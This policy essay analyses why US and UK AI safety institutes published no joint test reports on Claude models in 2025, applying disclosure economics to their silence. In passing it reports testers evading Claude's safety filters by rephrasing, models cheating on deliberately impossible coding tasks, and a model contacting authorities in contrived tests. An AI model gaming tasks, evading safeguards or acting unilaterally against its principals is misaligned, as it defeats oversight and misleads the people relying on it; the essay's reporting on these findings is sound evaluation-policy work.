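Developers can have commercial reasons to object to a report even if it contains nothing dangerous. The 2024 reports compared each model with its competitors, and o1 did much worse than the best competitor at software engineering. The institutes warned readers not to use such comparisons to choose between products, but a company might reasonably fear that customers would do so anyway.

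Confidentiality terms became explicit later. Morrison Foerster's *Trump Issues Executive Order Seeking to Promote Collaboration with AI Developers* describes the June 2026 plan for voluntary testing, which would protect early access to models with confidentiality, intellectual property and nondisclosure terms. A developer would want such terms, but their inclusion in the 2026 plan is not evidence that the August 2024 memorandum contained them.

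The US memorandum covering the 2025 tests was almost certainly the one already in force in November 2024, when the institutes published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its terms therefore can't have prohibited publication outright, although they may have required Anthropic's permission each time.

Anthropic also had little obvious reason to refuse. In the Claude 4 card, it published Apollo Research's advice against deploying an early version of Opus 4, which was probably as embarrassing as anything the institutes would have written. In March 2025 it was urging the White House to preserve the US institute, and a good public report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet would have helped its case. No report on a new OpenAI model appeared either, so refusal would explain the missing reports only if both companies had refused.

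### Staff time and the pace of releases

The institutes had little time to write fifty-page reports. NIST acknowledged that the testers of o1 had worked "in a limited time period with finite resources". If the US institute's count of more than 40 evaluations by May 2026 began with the memorandums of August 2024, it completed about two a month. Such a small office would have struggled to write a full report on each.

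Anthropic was also releasing models faster. The upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out 124 days after the original, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet followed 125 days later. Claude 4 came 87 days after that, and Opus 4.1 followed 75 days later. A report that took several months to write would have described a model that Anthropic had already replaced.

The institutes had worked faster in 2024, when they published two long reports 29 days apart on models released 44 days apart. The second report reused most of the first one's tests, and a third could have done the same.

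Lack of time is a good reason not to write fifty pages, but the US and UK governments could still have written a two-page report. Their joint assessment of Kimi K3 came out a week after the model did, and the UK institute tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 and summarised the results in little more than a week.

The institutes have had well over a year to publish results for Opus 4. If staff shortages were the only obstacle, some of the earlier results would probably have appeared by now.

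### The San Francisco meeting

The institutes may have meant the two 2024 reports as demonstrations, without planning to repeat them for every model. They published their report on the upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet on November 19, 2024, the day before the US Departments of Commerce and State opened the first meeting of an international network of AI safety institutes in San Francisco. A detailed report on a leading American model would have shown the other governments what a testing institute could do.

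This would help explain why the reports were exceptions, since no such meeting was approaching when the UK institute tested the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. If so, the lack of a joint report in 2025 needs no special explanation.

The o1 report is harder to explain this way, because it came out on December 18, four weeks after the meeting opened, when the institutes no longer had that audience to impress. They may have been finishing a project they had already begun, since OpenAI released the model only in December. But they evidently expected to run more joint tests, though not necessarily to publish more reports.

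A broader version of the explanation avoids this problem. Trump had won the election two weeks before the San Francisco meeting, and the US institute's leaders may have wanted to show the value of their work before he took office. That would explain both reports and the sudden stop. But there is no direct evidence for it, and it depends on the same change of government as the political explanation.

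### Why the June 2026 order came too late

The reported White House instruction to stop publishing can't explain why no joint report appeared in 2025, because it didn't reach the US institute until June 2026. By then, judging by the timing of the 2024 reports, a report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet was about 15 months overdue and one on Opus 4 about a year overdue.

The arrangement Gizmodo described, in which testing continues without publication, resembles what happened to the Claude results. It may reflect an older concern, since Anthropic was already worried about biological weapons in early 2025, as officials reportedly were in 2026.

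But the instruction is also evidence against an earlier ban. Budd (2026) understood it as telling the institute to stop publishing its findings on frontier models. Officials would have had less need to issue it if a general ban had already been in force. They may have been extending a narrower rule about American models, but no such rule is known. Informal reluctance, or a lack of interest from the institute's new leaders, fits the 2025 record at least as well as an order.

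### Why the UK institute did not publish alone

The UK institute had its own memorandum with Anthropic and, if it worked as it had in 2024, its own results, which it could apparently have published without the Americans. Its researchers included Claude 3.7 Sonnet in a public paper on self-replication that spring, so it was also willing to name the model.

The simplest explanation is the UK institute's earlier practice. It had promised to publish only a selection of its results. It published no report on the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which it tested without its US counterpart, but it did publish reports on the two models they tested together in 2024.

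This suggests that the Americans may have been the ones who wanted to publish. If so, a change of priorities in Washington would have been enough to end the joint reports, and the UK institute would then have gone back to private feedback and pooled results, such as the trends report it published in December 2025. The idea is plausible but rests on a pattern of only three tests.

Diplomacy may also have been a reason. If the UK institute had published its half of a joint test, readers would have asked about the American half. The institute had reasons to avoid that question in early 2025, because it depended on American companies for access to models and on its American counterpart for cooperation. Nothing on the public record confirms that it thought this way.

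Any such restraint had ended by November 2025, when the UK institute published its findings on sabotage by Claude Opus 4.5, although the US institute had tested the same model and published nothing. The UK institute may have felt freer to publish its own work on misalignment than results on weapons or from a shared programme of tests.

### Which explanation fits best

Political change in the United States, especially the US institute's new priorities, is the explanation that best fits the record. It explains the timing, the lack of reports on both OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, and the later reports on Chinese models. It doesn't fully explain only the British side, and the UK institute's existing habits probably account for the rest.

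The second most likely explanation is that publication depended on the developer's consent. This fits the list of published models almost as well as the first explanation, but the 2024 report on Claude shows that publication was possible under the same memorandum. How likely it is depends largely on terms that nobody outside the parties has seen.

Sensitivity is the third most likely explanation. It very likely kept the biology and chemistry results private, and would have under any administration, but it doesn't explain why the cyber and autonomy results are missing. Limited staff time ranks fourth because it would more readily explain a shorter or later report than no report. The weakest explanation is the narrow claim that the institutes published joint reports only for the San Francisco meeting, since the o1 report came out after it.

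Several of these causes could have worked together. An institute that had lost its director and feared losing its staff would have been less willing to spend weeks on a report, argue with security reviewers over what to cut, or press a company for permission.

The document most likely to settle the matter is the US institute's internal record of what it planned to do with the results, from February to June 2025. Different contents would support different explanations:

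| What the record might contain | Explanation it would support |
|---|---|
| A finished draft that Commerce officials refused to release | Political change |
| A draft that security reviewers blocked | Sensitivity |
| A request for Anthropic's permission and a refusal | Consent |
| A planned report that staff abandoned for lack of time | Staff time |
| A 2024 plan to publish only two reports | Demonstrations |

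The text of the August 2024 memorandum would be less informative. It would nearly rule out the explanation that Anthropic withheld consent if it gave the company no veto, but a veto clause would show only that this explanation was possible, not that Anthropic had used the veto.

Either document may be hard to get. The Information reported that the White House refused to release documents on the 2026 testing framework. NIST is a different agency and might respond differently, but it could still try to withhold commercial or security information.

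Anthropic could say on its own whether it had consented to a report. In September 2025, its co-founder Jack Clark answered written questions from Congress about government testing, but nobody appears to have asked him whether the company had ever objected to a report.

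## What outsiders can and cannot infer

Without the institutes' internal records, outsiders have to rely on two short paragraphs in Anthropic's cards, a few later remarks, and the absence of a government report. These support some conclusions much better than others:

| Conclusion | Support | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Both institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4 before release | Good | Anthropic's statements |
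| The tests covered CBRN weapons, cybersecurity and autonomy | Good | Anthropic's statements |
| The institutes received the capabilities report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Good | Anthropic's statement |
| They received the report on Opus 4 | Fair | Anthropic's promise |
| No finding led Anthropic to withhold either model | Weak | The releases themselves |
| The institutes agreed with the ASL decisions | None | |
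| They found nothing serious | None | |
| They had enough access to find serious problems | None for the capability tests | |

### What Anthropic's statements support

Anthropic's statements are good evidence that the tests took place. Either government could have contradicted a false claim, and in September 2025 both endorsed Anthropic's account of their work together. Anthropic had already provided its capabilities report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet when it published that model's card, but in the Claude 4 card it only promised to send one.

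Anthropic released the models, so no finding permanently prevented their release. But a finding could have led Anthropic to delay a release, strengthen safeguards, or train a model further, and the system cards might have read the same in each case. Some results may also have arrived too late to affect those decisions.

Outsiders can also weakly infer that the institutes probably didn't tell Anthropic that Claude 3.7 Sonnet had crossed the company's threshold for chemical weapons. Anthropic relied on the institutes' analysis in this area and had no tests of its own to weigh against it, so such a finding would have made ASL-2 very hard to justify. This inference assumes that Anthropic applied its policy honestly and that the institutes' analysis covered this model, which the card doesn't establish.

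### Agreement, clean results and access

No public record shows that the institutes agreed with either ASL decision, and their 2024 disclaimer suggests they may not have formed an opinion.

The models' release is also poor evidence that the institutes found nothing serious. Apollo Research advised against deploying an early snapshot of Opus 4, and Anthropic changed the model and released a later version. If Anthropic had written only that Apollo conducted an "independent assessment", readers might have assumed that Apollo was satisfied.

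Government testers found weaknesses in the safeguards for Opus 4, some of them before deployment. The public learned of this in September 2025, sixteen weeks after the release. The findings don't show that the release was a mistake, because such tests are meant to find weaknesses and Anthropic fixed at least some of them. But readers would have been wrong to conclude that the testers had found no serious problems just because the card didn't mention any.

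Private testers also got past these safeguards. Zvi quotes Adam Gleave of the research organisation FAR.AI, whose team defeated the input filter with a "simple, repeatable trick" in a six-hour test. The team could usually avoid the output filter by rephrasing its questions. Outsiders don't know whether the institutes had already reported the same trick.

Outsiders can go wrong when they infer testers' level of access from what a company doesn't say. In 2024, Stein-Perlman guessed from what Anthropic had left out that the UK institute had only shallow access to the original Claude 3.5 Sonnet. He contrasted Anthropic with Google DeepMind, which had let outside testers turn its safety filters down or off.

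The same reasoning would have been unreliable a year later. The Claude 4 card did not mention any special access for the institutes, but Anthropic disclosed in September 2025 that they had worked with helpful-only models and models without safeguards. Stein-Perlman may still have been right about the 2024 test. But Anthropic sometimes leaves out details that would reflect well on it, so when a card doesn't mention a kind of access, that is weak evidence that the testers lacked it. The September disclosure doesn't show which version of Opus 4 the institutes used in their capability tests.

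### The argument that silence is bad news

In 1981, two economists published a formal argument for treating silence as bad news. In *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, Grossman (1981) imagined a seller of boxes of apples. Buyers know that a box holds between zero and 100 apples and that the seller has counted them. The seller can be vague or say nothing, but can't lie.

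If a seller claims that a box contains "at least six" apples, buyers conclude that it contains exactly six, because a seller with seven would have said so and charged more. If the seller says nothing, buyers conclude that the box is empty. The seller therefore does best by disclosing the exact number.

*Good News and Bad News* (Milgrom, 1981) reached the same result for a salesman who can conceal facts about a product but not misreport them. The buyer responds with "extreme skepticism", assuming that any withheld information is very unfavourable, so the salesman's best response is to disclose everything.

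*Module 4*, a set of lecture notes from Duke University (Jiang, 2025), illustrates the logic with a numerical example. A manager wants to sell a firm for as much as possible. Only the manager knows the firm's value, which is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

1. If nobody disclosed, buyers would pay the average value, 1/2.
2. Managers of firms worth more than 1/2 would then disclose, to get a better price.
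3. Buyers would infer that a silent manager's firm is worth between 0 and 1/2, and would pay 1/4.
4. Managers of firms worth between 1/4 and 1/2 would then disclose, and the price of a silent manager's firm would fall to 1/8.

Economists call this process "unravelling". It continues until the best firm whose manager stays silent is worth no more than the average of all such firms:

v* = E[v | v ≤ v*]

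Here v is a firm's value, v* is the highest value at which a manager stays silent, and E is the average value of the firms that meet the condition after the bar. When all values from 0 to 1 are equally likely, that average is v*/2, so the equation holds only if v* is 0. Every manager whose firm is worth more than 0 therefore discloses, and buyers are right to assume that a silent firm is worth 0.

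Applied to Claude, the argument would be that someone would have published a reassuring government result, so the lack of one implies that the result was bad. This inference holds only if the silent party controls disclosure, benefits from good news, and can disclose easily and credibly, and if the audience knows that it has results to disclose.

### Whether the conditions hold

#### Control over disclosure

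Anthropic resembles the seller in these models because a reassuring result would have helped it. But outsiders don't know whether its agreements allowed it to publish the institutes' findings.

Unlike Anthropic, the institutes don't sell Claude, and an alarming result could help a testing body show why governments need it. The UK institute later published worrying results about Anthropic's Mythos models. Its silence in 2025 is therefore weak evidence that it was hiding bad news.

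A joint report also needed the agreement of both institutes and perhaps Anthropic. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the three would independently agree to publish a harmless result 70% of the time. All three would agree only 34% of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so about two-thirds of harmless results would stay private.

#### The cost of disclosure

Even a small disclosure cost stops the unravelling early. In Jiang's example, suppose disclosing costs the manager c. A manager at the threshold v* gets v* − c by disclosing and v*/2 by staying silent, and these are equal when v* = 2c. At a cost of 0.1, managers of firms worth less than 0.2 stay silent, while at 0.5 nobody discloses and outsiders learn nothing from silence.

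Publishing would have required staff time and security review from the institutes and, in the United States, carried political risk. The institutes published no findings from these tests in any domain, which looks more like one decision about the whole report than a separate decision about each domain. Security concerns were greatest for biological and chemical weapons and smallest for autonomy, so if the institutes had decided separately, their silence on autonomy would be the most suspicious.

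Bond and Zeng (2018) show that silence can be the safest choice when the speaker is unsure what the audience prefers. The US institute may have been in that position in early 2025. Its new political leaders might have disliked a finding of danger because it would have strengthened the case for regulation, or they might have seen a finding of safety as proof that the testing was unnecessary.

Anthropic's reputation suffered when it reported in the Claude 4 card that Opus 4 sometimes tried to contact the authorities in contrived tests. Several people announced that they would stop using Claude. Zvi, who collected the reactions, pointed out that other companies' models did the same thing. He quotes Ethan Mollick's warning that "now more labs will hide results", and David Manheim's comparison of Anthropic to the only car company to publish how many people its cars killed or injured. Such a company,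 Manheim said, would look "monstrously unsafe" even though it had the clearest incentive to improve.

A company may therefore keep quiet about a result that is no worse than its competitors'. But Anthropic risked criticism when it published Apollo's findings, so fear of criticism probably doesn't fully explain its silence about the institutes.

#### Credibility

Grossman's argument covers only claims that buyers can check easily, such as a diamond's weight. It does not cover a doctor's claim to be "the best ulcer doctor in the world." A joint report with tasks and scores would be fairly easy to check. A statement from Anthropic that the institutes were reassured would be closer to the doctor's claim, although the institutes could object if it were false. Weapons results are the hardest to check because much of the evidence has to stay secret.

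#### Knowledge that results exist

The system cards show that the institutes tested Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4, but not whether a short test produced a clear answer or whether anyone in government tested Sonnet 4.

This kind of doubt greatly weakens the argument. Suppose buyers in Jiang's example think there is only a 50% chance that the manager knows the firm's value, and that a manager who doesn't know it has to stay silent. Firms with uninformed managers are worth 1/2 on average. Their managers' silence makes the silence of those hiding bad news look less suspicious, and the threshold becomes:

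v* = (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × v* × v*/2) ÷ (0.5 + 0.5 × v*)

The solution is about 0.41, so silence now lowers the buyers' estimate from 0.50 to about 0.41, rather than to zero as it did when they were certain that the manager knew.

Milgrom makes an even stronger assumption, that the buyer can verify a statement such as "I have reported everything I know." Readers of Anthropic's September 2025 post can't do this. They learned of some weaknesses in the safeguards but can't tell how many findings remain private.

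#### Evidence from markets and experiments

Theory predicts that sellers will voluntarily disclose everything, and *Quality Disclosure and Certification* (Dranove and Jin, 2010) reviews research on why they don't. *Incomplete Disclosure*, by Bederson, Jin and colleagues, shows that even good results can go unpublished. Restaurants in Maricopa County could choose whether to post their hygiene grades online, and they did so after only 58% of inspections. Worse grades generally made posting less likely, but among restaurants with an A, the better ones posted less often than the weaker ones. The researchers think the best restaurants may have stayed silent to show that they didn't need to advertise a grade.

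People also tend to be too trusting when information is withheld. *Is No News (Perceived as) Bad News?* describes laboratory experiments in which participants disclosed private information when it was favourable and withheld it when it was less so. Recipients were not sceptical enough of silence unless they got repeated feedback. Readers of system cards seldom get such feedback, because the missing results rarely come out later, so they may be more likely to give a company too much credit than too little.

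### A worked example

Bayes' rule shows how much silence should change a reader's estimate:

P(serious | silence) = P(silence | serious) × P(serious) ÷ P(silence)

Here "serious" means that the testers made a serious finding, and P(serious | silence) is the probability that they did, given that nobody published the results. All the figures below are invented.

Suppose a reader puts the chance of a serious finding at 20% before knowing whether anyone will publish the results. If the results are equally likely to go unpublished whatever the testers find, the chance is still 20% when nothing is published.

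Now suppose that a result has a 95% chance of going unpublished if it includes a serious finding and a 50% chance otherwise. Out of 1,000 tested models, 200 would have serious findings, and 190 of those results would go unpublished. Of the other 800 results, 400 would go unpublished. The chance that an unpublished result includes a serious finding is then 190 ÷ 590, or about 32%.

Other assumptions give very different answers:

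| Assumption | Silence if serious | Silence otherwise | Chance of a serious finding, given silence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silence is unrelated to the result | 90% | 90% | 20% |
| Testers publish half of the harmless results | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| Testers publish very little of anything | 95% | 90% | 21% |
| Testers prefer to publicise serious findings | 60% | 90% | 14% |
| Complete unravelling | 100% | 0% | 100% |

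The third row probably best fits the US institute in 2025, because the institute had apparently stopped publishing reports on American models. The lack of a report on Opus 4 also adds little evidence beyond the lack of one on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because the same policy or habit could explain both.

Silence is therefore only weak evidence of a serious finding. The greater loss to readers is the reassurance that publication would provide. Under the assumptions in the second row, the testers would publish 400 harmless results and ten serious ones, so knowing only that a report was published would cut the chance of a serious finding from 20% to about 2%.

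### What readers can check in published results

Anthropic has corrected several figures in the Claude 4 card since May 2025. One correction concerns the "impossible tasks", coding problems that the model can't solve honestly because of a deliberate bug or another obstacle. Anthropic measured how often each model cheated, with and without an instruction not to.

Anthropic first reported that, with the instruction, Opus 4 cheated 5% of the time and Sonnet 4 10%. In the August addendum, Anthropic corrected these figures to 19% and 7%, so Sonnet 4 now appears better than Opus 4 at following the instruction.

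Anthropic updated the figures in the September edition of the card but left the caption's old claim that the instruction reduced cheating more than ninefold for Opus 4 and 4.5-fold for Sonnet 4. Readers can find the mistake by dividing the numbers in the table. Both models cheated 51% of the time without the instruction, so the correct reductions are about 2.7-fold for Opus 4 (51 ÷ 19) and 7.3-fold for Sonnet 4 (51 ÷ 7).

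The other correction concerns biological weapons. The research organisation SecureBio had created a test of whether a model could design DNA fragments that would assemble into dangerous viruses and also evade DNA manufacturers' screening. In the May card, Anthropic noted that the new models did worse on the first criterion and attributed this to "differences in how the newer models approach molecular biology techniques".

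In August, Anthropic disclosed that the card had shown the wrong scores for the first and fourth criteria. The drop that the card explained scientifically may therefore have been partly or wholly a reporting error. The September edition still contains the explanation, and its list of changes doesn't mention the wrong scores. Anthropic reported no change to its main finding, that no model completed the whole task.

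Outsiders can also see smaller discrepancies. In February 2025, Anthropic reported that Claude 3.7 Sonnet beat the experts on 17 of 33 questions about biological weapons. Three months later, it reported the same model's score as 18. The difference doesn't matter much, and Anthropic acknowledged that human grading made this test unreliable, but the two figures give readers some idea of how much the score might vary.

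None of these errors appears to have affected a decision about safeguards. The institutes' unpublished results could contain similar errors, as their 2024 report on o1 did. Anthropic drew on the unpublished results when it chose the safety level for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but only the institutes and the people they shared the results with can check them for mistakes.

Publishing test results also lets outsiders challenge how a company responded to them. After reading Apollo's findings, one critic quoted by Zvi compared Anthropic to a patient who never has a dangerously high blood pressure reading rechecked. Zvi agreed that Anthropic should have given Apollo a chance to test the corrected model. Outsiders can't raise the same question about the institutes' tests because they don't know what the institutes found the first time.

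### Whether undisclosed tests give false assurance

Stein-Perlman considered even a shallow test better than nothing, but his worry about what it might miss supports a broader objection to the 2025 cards, which is that Anthropic gained credibility by naming two government institutes but gave readers no way to judge the tests. Anthropic could have written the same paragraph after a thorough test that found nothing or a superficial one that missed everything.

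Anthropic's wording adds to this concern because readers may take the existence of the tests as a reason for confidence in the model. Anthropic wrote in the Claude 4 card that the institutes' evaluations "provide a more thorough understanding of potential risks before deployment". In the August addendum, it relied on the same evaluations in place of new government tests of Opus 4.1.

Defenders of private testing can reply that it is mainly meant to inform developers and governments. Anthropic redesigned part of its safeguards after an attack by government testers, which protected the public without the public knowing. Zvi, who credits Peter Wildeford with drawing attention to the institutes' role in testing Opus 4, argues that government testers are especially useful for nuclear and other risks where "key information is classified". A different agency did the nuclear testing, but the same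 reasoning applies to chemical and biological weapons. If governments had to publish everything, developers might share less with them, and testers might avoid the most sensitive questions.

This is a good defence of the tests but a weak defence of citing them as assurance. Private testing can make a model safer without giving outsiders much reason to believe it is safe. Mentioning the tests is still better than concealing them, because legislators and journalists then know there are results to ask for. Anthropic could have avoided most of the objection by adding that the institutes had not endorsed its decision and that their findings would remain private.

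### Proposals for reporting outside tests

Zvi argued in May 2025 that government testing and the sharing of capabilities reports "shouldn't be optional" for models as capable as Opus 4. Such a requirement would guarantee governments access but would not by itself give the public any information.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent critic of AI companies whom Zvi quotes at length, went further and suggested that lawmakers appoint independent observers with the power to test models and report the results "whether the companies like that or not". He also warned against attacking companies for results they disclose voluntarily, because this teaches them to stop looking or stop reporting.

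His proposal would remove the developer's control over publication and spread the reputational harm across all companies, but it would not protect the observers from the government that appointed them. The White House's reported instruction to the US institute in June 2026 illustrates this risk. Observers would need a legal duty to publish, or at least the right to do so without political approval.

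Neither California's law nor the EU's voluntary code, both adopted since then, clearly requires developers to publish what outside testers found. Senator Budd supported publication in a 2026 letter but did not propose what a report should contain.

Public scoring is another way to encourage disclosure. Stanford CRFM's *Anthropic Transparency Report* gives the company a point for disclosing how it acquires training data, based mainly on a passage in the Claude 4 card that lists the kinds of sources it used, such as public web pages and data from contractors. A similar score for outside tests would need to reward findings as well as the testers' names. Otherwise a developer could earn it with a paragraph like those in the 2025 cards.

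### What a safe public summary could contain

A useful summary would not need to include dangerous details. Anthropic, the institutes or other testers have already published each of the following kinds of information about some model:

| Information | What readers could judge | Earlier example |
|---|---|---|
| The version tested and how it differed from the released one | Whether the results still apply | The UK institute's tests of Claude Opus 4.5 |
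| The dates and length of the tests | How thorough they could have been | Deloitte's three days of questioning the Claude 4 models |
| Access to helpful-only models and other tools | Whether the testers could bring out dangerous abilities | Anthropic's September 2025 post |
| The domains each institute tested | What nobody in government examined | The 2024 joint reports |
| A general conclusion for each domain | Whether the model was more dangerous than its predecessor | Deloitte's findings on biological weapons |
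| The testers' view of the developer's risk assessment | Whether they agreed with it | METR's review of Anthropic's sabotage report |
| What the testers withheld, and why | Whether the gaps had a reason | Anthropic's statement on nuclear tests |

The testers should write the summary, or at least approve the text. It could be short, like the subsection of about a page that Anthropic gave the UK institute's work in the Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card.

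The general conclusion is the most difficult item. Even without technical details, a statement that a model gives substantial help with chemical weapons could attract the people most likely to misuse it. The testers might need to withhold some conclusions, but they should not withhold only the alarming ones. If they published every reassuring result on biological weapons and withheld every alarming one, readers would quickly learn what a missing result meant, as Grossman's buyers do with an unlabelled box. The UK institute avoided this problem in 2024 by withholding its biology findings on both models. A fixed rule like this would protect sensitive results and still let the testers publish on cyberattacks and autonomy.
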